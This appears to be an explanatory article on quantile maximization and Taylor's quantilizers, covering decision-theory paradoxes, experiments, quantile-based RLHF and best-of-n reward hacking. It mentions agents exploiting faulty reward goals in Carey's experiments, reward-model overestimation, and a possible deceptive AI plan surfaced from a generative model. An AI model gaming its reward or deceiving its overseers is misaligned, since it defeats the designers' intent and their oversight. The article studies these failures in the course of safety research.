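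In the comments, Alex Mennen objected that a procedure that fails on a problem as easy as the isolated seatbelt can't be trusted on harder ones. Mennen also argued that it refuses the mugger for the wrong reason. A median maximizer treats the mugging and the seatbelt as the same problem, a small sacrifice weighed against an unlikely large effect, so it neither pays the mugger nor wears the seatbelt. If the best defense of the median is that it approximates the mean, that is a reason to use the mean instead. An expected utility maximizer whose utility has an upper limit can also refuse the mugger.

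Mennen's example of house insurance is harder to answer. A fire puts the owner in the worse half of outcomes with or without insurance, so a median maximizer sees no value in the policy. Armstrong replied that the agent should consider the decision together with all its other financial decisions. This helps only if those decisions make the owner's wealth so uncertain that it might still be above the median after an insured fire. Armstrong agreed that the rule works badly on isolated problems but maintained that it improves as decisions accumulate. It does improve when many small, independent gains and losses add up, but people buy insurance to protect against a single large loss.

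As a compromise, another commenter suggested averaging n random draws from a lottery and taking the median of that average. With n = 1 this is the lottery's median, and as n grows it usually approaches the mean. With n = 100 it mostly ignores outcomes with a probability below about 1 percent.

### Independence and changes of mind

Another reason Armstrong's agent chooses a whole policy at once is that a quantile maximizer violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them.

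Suppose A pays 5 for certain, and B pays 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A median maximizer prefers B, because its median is 6 and A's is 5. Now suppose each option has a 20 percent chance of being replaced by 0. A pays 5 with probability 0.8, so its median is still 5. B pays 6 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so its median drops to 0, and the agent prefers A. One commenter on Armstrong's post compared such reversals to a diner who orders ice cream instead of cake, hears that the kitchen may have run out of both, and switches to cake.

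If the agent faces the 20 percent risk before it chooses, it prefers A until the risk is resolved, then B if it survives. Someone could exploit this reversal by charging the agent to swap tickets. Suppose it starts with a ticket for B. It will pay 1 to swap that for a ticket for A, because doing so raises its median from 0 to 4. If it survives, it will pay another 0.5 to swap back, leaving it with its original ticket and a loss of 1.5.

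De Castro and Galvao trace the problem to the lack of a "law of iterated quantiles". A mean can be calculated in stages. B's mean after the risk is 3.6 if the agent survives and 0 if not, and the probability-weighted average of these, 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88, is B's mean before the risk. Calculating a median in stages can give the wrong answer. B's median after the risk is 6 if the agent survives and 0 if not, and the probability-weighted median of these is 6, but B's median before the risk is 0.

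Their 2019 dynamic, or recursive, model avoids this because it values a plan in stages, working backwards from the last. In the example, B is worth 6 and A is worth 5 both before and after the risk, so the agent never wants to swap. De Castro and Galvao conclude that, because of this consistency over time, no one can exploit the agent as above.

However, the agent no longer maximizes a quantile of what it finally gets. It values B at 6 in advance, although B will probably yield nothing. The gap grows with the number of stages. If a prize requires surviving ten rounds, each with probability 0.6, the chance of winning it is 0.6 percent, yet the staged median is the full prize. A single median over final outcomes ignores the prize. The value the model gives an unlikely prize therefore depends on how many stages the uncertainty is divided into. Armstrong's agent avoids this by committing to A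 at the start, but it must then keep to A even when it would rather have B.

### Diversification and insurance

Banks measure risk with Value at Risk, a quantile of the distribution of losses. Philippe Artzner and colleagues criticized it in 1999 because it can make a diversified portfolio look riskier than a concentrated one. Quantile maximization has the same property. Suppose two independent bonds each pay 100 with probability 0.96 and otherwise nothing, and an investor with τ = 0.05 can buy either two units of one bond or one unit of each. Two units of one bond pay nothing with probability 0.04, so the 0.05-quantile of their payoff is 200. With one unit of each, the probability that at least one bond fails is about 0.08, so the 0.05-quantile is only 100. The rule therefore chooses the concentrated portfolio, even though both portfolios have the same expected payoff and the concentrated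 one is far more likely to pay nothing.

| Purchase | Chance of 0 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 200 | 0.05-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same bond | 4% | 0% | 96% | 200 |
| One of each | 0.16% | 7.68% | 92.16% | 100 |

The investor buys two of the same bond, although this makes losing everything 25 times as likely. An investor with τ = 0.04 would buy one of each.

Rostek replied that the criticism is about what mean maximizers want from a risk measure. Banks typically use Value at Risk to limit such people's choices, not as the quantity to maximize. A quantile maximizer cares about downside risk, the chance of falling below some level, which applies even to outcomes that have no numerical values or no mean. Rostek explained the bond investor's choice but gave no reason to make it, and accepted that the rule should not be used where the spread of outcomes matters.

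Rostek also derived a testable prediction from the rule's odd implications for insurance, using a simplified model of Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug program. If insurance is fairly priced, every risk-averse expected utility maximizer buys full cover, but among quantile maximizers only those with τ = 0 do. Those with higher τ buy less cover, and some buy none.

### Do people choose this way?

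In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (2020), de Castro, Galvao and colleagues tested the rule on 61 University of Arizona undergraduates. Each student made 242 choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6 or $10, and a riskier one. The riskier lottery paid $2 or $16 in half the choices and $2 or $24 in the other half. The chance of the lower payoff in each lottery ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raising $16 to $24 doesn't change the order of the payoffs, so a strict quantile maximizer would choose the same way in both halves.

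The researchers fitted two models to each student's choices, each with one adjustable parameter: quantile maximization with an unknown τ, and expected utility with the utility function x^γ. Quantile maximization predicted the choices better for 19 to 25 students and expected utility for 35 to 40, with one or two ties, depending on the cutoff used to turn the models' probabilities into predictions. The average difference in accuracy was only about one percentage point. The average estimated τ was 0.42, and about 80 percent of the estimates lay between 0.3 and 0.6.

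In the second part, the students chose one of six rules for a computer to follow on their behalf. Three of the rules maximized average earnings, the average square root of earnings or the average square of earnings. The other three were quantile rules, which maximized the amount that the student had at least a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of earning. Over eight rounds with different payoffs, the share of students choosing a quantile rule ranged from 38 to 56 percent.

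Nineteen students chose quantile rules in at least five rounds, and 29 chose averages that often. This is weak evidence, because random picking would put about 22 students in each group. The counts for at least seven rounds are more informative, because 10 students chose quantile rules and 12 chose averages, while random picking would give about two each. So a minority seem to prefer quantile rules when someone describes the rules to them. The study used small stakes and did not test quantile rules against theories in which people misjudge probabilities, such as prospect theory.

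*Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who could clearly see how the payoff distributions differed chose portfolios closer to those of a quantile maximizer than to those of an investor who trades off mean against variance. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* applies the recursive model to US consumption data and estimates a τ that indicates slight risk aversion.

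### Health policy and language models

Manski and Mullahy apply the rule to a population. Their planner ranks policies by a quantile of welfare across people, while a utilitarian would use the mean. Choosing a lower quantile expresses a stronger aversion to inequality, and choosing the lowest gives John Rawls's rule of maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person.

The main example is the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments by their average effect in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and death counts as 0. In surveys, some people rate certain conditions as worse than death, but the standard questions limit how negative an answer can be. Analysts often estimate the values beyond the limit by assuming that the true values follow a bell curve, and the resulting mean is sensitive to that assumption. A quantile avoids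 the problem if it lies above the answers at the limit. For example, if 10 percent of people are at the limit, the median is the same however far below the limit their true values lie.

Manski and Mullahy consider it indefensible to treat the utilitarian mean as the only reasonable standard, but they leave open which quantile a planner should use. The choice matters because the outcomes being ranked now belong to different people. A planner who maximizes the median gains nothing by helping someone who would stay below it.

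*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses quantiles to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, trains a model to maximize its average score from a reward function based on human judgements. Rare harmful answers have little effect on that average. The paper's method, Quantile-Guided Alignment, lets a developer set a target for any quantile of the reward, such as the lowest 5 percent of answers, and adjusts the reward to enforce it. In tests on conversation and code generation, it significantly improved the targeted parts of the distribution while maintaining overall performance.

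Here the quantiles act as constraints on ordinary training, much as Value at Risk limits a bank, so this is not quantile maximization in Manski's sense. A developer can set several of these constraints at once. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes a related method that replaces a limit on the average harmfulness of answers with conditions on the whole distribution of harmfulness. Its models gave less harmful answers than models trained with the average limit and were about as helpful.

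## How quantilizers work and how they differ

A quantile maximizer relies on its utility function to rank outcomes correctly. Taylor designed the quantilizer for cases where the utility function omits something its designers care about. In an example from MIRI, an AI system is tasked only with making money on the stock market. Its utility function doesn't account for market crashes, so an expected utility maximizer would choose a plan that causes one if it earned slightly more than the alternatives.

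The designers can't list everything they have left out of the utility function. But they may know of a source, such as human traders, whose actions rarely do serious harm. Taylor's proposal uses the utility function to choose among such actions, while limiting how far the choice can depart from what the source would normally produce.

### The procedure

The base distribution gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. A q-quantilizer then follows four steps:

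1. Calculate the expected utility of every action.
2. Sort the actions from the highest expected utility to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If an action would push the total past q, include only the part of its probability that fits.
4. Draw one action at random from this top group, in proportion to the probability that each action has in it.

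The top fraction is a share of probability, so the number of actions doesn't matter. Splitting one action into a thousand trivial variants doesn't give it a larger share of the top group, because the variants divide the original probability among them.

Suppose the actions are lottery A, which pays 5 for sure, lottery B, which pays 6 with probability 0.6, and lottery C, which pays 10,000 with probability 0.01. The base distribution chooses A with probability 0.89, B with 0.01 and C with 0.10, and q is 0.2. C has the highest expected utility, 100, and fills half of the top group. A comes next, with 5, and fills the other half. The quantilizer therefore picks A and C with equal probability and never picks B.

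### The bound on hidden costs

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action that lies wholly in the top group has Q(a) = D(a)/q, because step 4 scales up a total of q to a total of 1. An action that lies only partly in the group has less than that, and every other action has zero. So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

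Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm that the utility function omits, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions have hidden costs or how large those costs are.

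The table shows what happens if one of the lotteries has a hidden cost of 8. The median maximizer always chooses B, and the expected utility maximizer always chooses C.

| Hidden cost | Base distribution's expected cost | Bound for q = 0.2 | Quantilizer | Median maximizer | Expected utility maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on C | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 on B | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

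When the cost is on C, the quantilizer loses 4 in expectation, which equals the bound. The median maximizer loses nothing, but only because it happens to prefer a different lottery. When the cost is on B, the median maximizer loses the full 8, 100 times the base distribution's expected cost.

The bound is relative, so it doesn't guarantee that the cost is small. If C's hidden cost were 8,000, the expected cost would be 800 under the base distribution and 4,000 under the quantilizer, far more than the quantilizer's expected utility of 52.5.

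### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden costs are.

To see why, suppose a rule chooses some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q. If only that action has a hidden cost, the rule breaks the bound. So a rule that always respects the bound must give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the most expected utility within those caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

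The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so no action can be better than the utility function implies. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to b, and the base distribution's average hidden cost minus its average hidden benefit is at most k, then the quantilizer's expected hidden loss can be as high as:

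k/q + b(1 − q)/q

The second term appears because hidden benefits can offset hidden costs. Suppose A and B each have a hidden benefit of 1 and C has a hidden cost of 9. Under the base distribution these cancel out, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9, and the designers might conclude that nothing is wrong. But the quantilizer picks C half the time, so its expected net cost is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.

If hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer with q below 1 no longer offers the best guarantee. Carey showed that when only the hidden costs have a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation of the base distribution or pure optimization. When neither costs nor benefits have a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee. Taylor had already found that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

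### The two rules side by side

| | Quantile maximizer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the quantile lies | In the outcomes of each option | In the actions of a base distribution |
| Choice | Fixed, apart from ties | Random |
| Base distribution | Not needed | Essential |
| Utility of outcomes | Ordinal | Cardinal |
| Low setting | Small τ means caution | Small q means hard optimization |

Unlike the median maximizer, the quantilizer considers only C's mean, so it treats C exactly as it would treat a sure payment of 100.

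This makes the quantilizer sensitive to the scale of utility. On the logarithmic scale, where A has the highest expected utility, it always picks A, because A's base probability is above 0.2. But once the quantilizer has calculated the actions' expected utilities, only their order matters.

Errors about the size of a payoff can also mislead the quantilizer. If C's prize is 100 but someone typed 10,000, the quantilizer still picks C half the time. The bound covers this mistake, because overstating C's expected utility by 99 has the same effect as a hidden loss of 99. The quantilizer's expected loss is 49.5, five times the base distribution's 9.9.

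Changing the base distribution can change the quantilizer's behavior even if the lotteries stay the same. If C's base probability rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the quantilizer would always pick C. A median maximizer's choice would not change, because it doesn't use a base distribution.

Lowering τ makes a quantile maximizer more cautious, but lowering q makes a quantilizer less cautious. At q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q falls toward 0, it comes closer to always taking the action with the highest expected utility among those the base distribution allows.

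### Combining them

The proof of the cost bound does not depend on how the quantilizer ranks actions, so the bound would still hold if a designer ranked actions by a τ-quantile of their outcomes instead of by expected utility.

Ranking by median gives the order B, A, C. With q = 0.2, B contributes 0.01 to the top group and A contributes the other 0.19, so the combined rule picks B 5 percent of the time and A 95 percent. If B carries a hidden loss of 8, the combined rule's expected loss is 0.4, which equals the bound, while the plain median maximizer loses 8.

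The combined rule chooses using only the ranking of outcomes, and the mistyped prize doesn't affect it. However, it loses the optimality theorem, which concerns expected utility. Its expected utility is 4.93, compared with 52.5 for the ordinary quantilizer and about 14.5 for the base distribution. Like the median, it also ignores disasters whose probability is below one half, so only the base distribution protects against a known but unlikely disaster.

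### How keeping the best scores favors quantiles

A designer can also end up maximizing a quantile by accident. The cross-entropy method searches for solutions by repeatedly drawing candidates from a distribution, scoring them, and shifting the distribution toward the top few percent. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when the scores are noisy, this method optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its expected value.

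Suppose the search starts with equal numbers of the three lotteries A, B and C, scores each candidate by a single random payoff, and keeps the top 10 percent. Winning C tickets make up 0.33 percent of the draws, and winning B tickets make up 20 percent. The top 10 percent therefore contains every winning C ticket, and winning B tickets fill the remaining places, about 97 percent of the total. Further rounds bring B's share close to 100 percent. B has the lowest mean of the three lotteries but the highest 0.9-quantile. If the search keeps only the top 0.5 percent, it ends with C, which has the highest 0.995-quantile.

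Goschin and colleagues proposed a variant, Proportional CE, that does optimize expected value. A quantilizer that scored each action by one noisy trial would have the same problem. With the original base distribution and q = 0.2, it would pick C 0.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The cost bound would survive a single round of selection, since no action can take up more than its full base probability, but each further round could multiply the expected cost by 1/q again.

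### Repeated choices

The bound compounds in a similar way when a quantilizer makes a series of choices. Suppose an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount each time. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers are always above 0.875, which happens with probability 1/64 under the base distribution. A harm that occurs only when both numbers are that high becomes 64 times as likely, even though quantilizing a single choice makes any outcome of that choice at most 8 times as likely.

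If the harms of separate choices add up, the total still stays within 1/q times the base distribution's. That limit can fail when harm depends on the pattern of choices. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base probability of one half for each. No single trade can be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. But if another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and runs the result as software, a million harmless-looking trades could spell out a dangerous program.

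One remedy is to quantilize the whole series at once. In the number game, the agent would then draw from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. This restores the limit of 8, but the average total falls from 1.875 to about 1.67.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea for agents that move between a finite number of states. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. Kosoy's agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

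average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in a state under the policy to time spent there under the base policy)

where η is a number that sets how heavily possible penalties count. Because the ratio covers the agent's whole run, it doesn't compound from one step to the next. Kosoy also proved that finding such a policy is not fundamentally harder for a computer than ordinary optimization. The method does assume that penalties belong to states. It would catch the trading program only if the description of a state included the record of past trades.

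### Where the base distribution comes from

Every guarantee so far is relative to the base distribution. If one in a thousand actions drawn from it is catastrophic and q is 0.01, the bound allows the quantilizer to choose a catastrophic action up to one time in ten.

A good base distribution can rule out some dangerous shortcuts. Critics of satisficers, agents that accept any action above a set standard, point out that a satisficer might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to meet the standard. MIRI notes that a quantilizer would avoid this if its base distribution assigned a very low probability to handing decisions over to a maximizer.

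Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good and capable person would carry out a task. The model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. If the quantilizer searches through many outputs for an unusually effective one, it may find the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to such a model, because any increase in the quantilizer's power weakens its safety guarantee. One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems without a trusted base distribution, and shouldn't be expected to make the base distribution itself safer.

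### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's stated goal differed from the real one. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to drive out of a valley to a finish line, but it was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, it was supposed to move a hopping robot forward, but it was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, it was rewarded for its score, but the designer did not want it to collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

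Humans supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations of each task. Carey's quantilizers learned to imitate the demonstrations that ranked highest on the stated goal, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and another that used reinforcement learning to maximize the stated goal.

The maximizing agent exploited the faulty goal in all three tasks, by parking on the right-hand hill, leaning until the robot fell over, and trapping the ball. The quantilizers did better than this agent every time, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These included Video Pinball, the only task where hidden rewards had an upper limit and the theoretical guarantee therefore applied. Carey pointed out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution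 and learned only an approximation of the top group, either of which could weaken the guarantee.

### Picking the best of n samples

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n actions from the base distribution D and take the one with the highest expected utility. An action a can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × D(a). This method, called best-of-n sampling, therefore satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

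The choices differ. With n = 5, the method picks C whenever C appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Otherwise, it almost always picks A. If C carries a hidden loss of 8, the expected loss is about 3.3, slightly less than the quantilizer's 4.

Developers already use best-of-n with language models. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and a separate reward model, which predicts how good people would find each answer, selects the one with the highest score. Because predicted scores can differ from true quality, the highest of many scores is likely to be an overestimate. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, or rise and then fall while the predicted score keeps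 climbing. They used this result to build HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the n at which to stop.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined answers from several language models and found that quality rarely fell, and did so only in code generation. They also produced a fall in mathematics by giving a reward model the answers without the questions. The share of correct answers then peaked at n = 4 and was about 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. When the reward model was also given the questions, there was no clear decline.

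Gui and colleagues trace the difference to the reward model's largest errors. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and the errors follow a bell curve, average quality keeps improving as n grows. If the errors instead have fat tails, the top scores eventually reflect only error, and average quality falls back to that of a random answer. This problem may not show up in a test with a small n, because a fault confined to the top 0.1 percent of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000.
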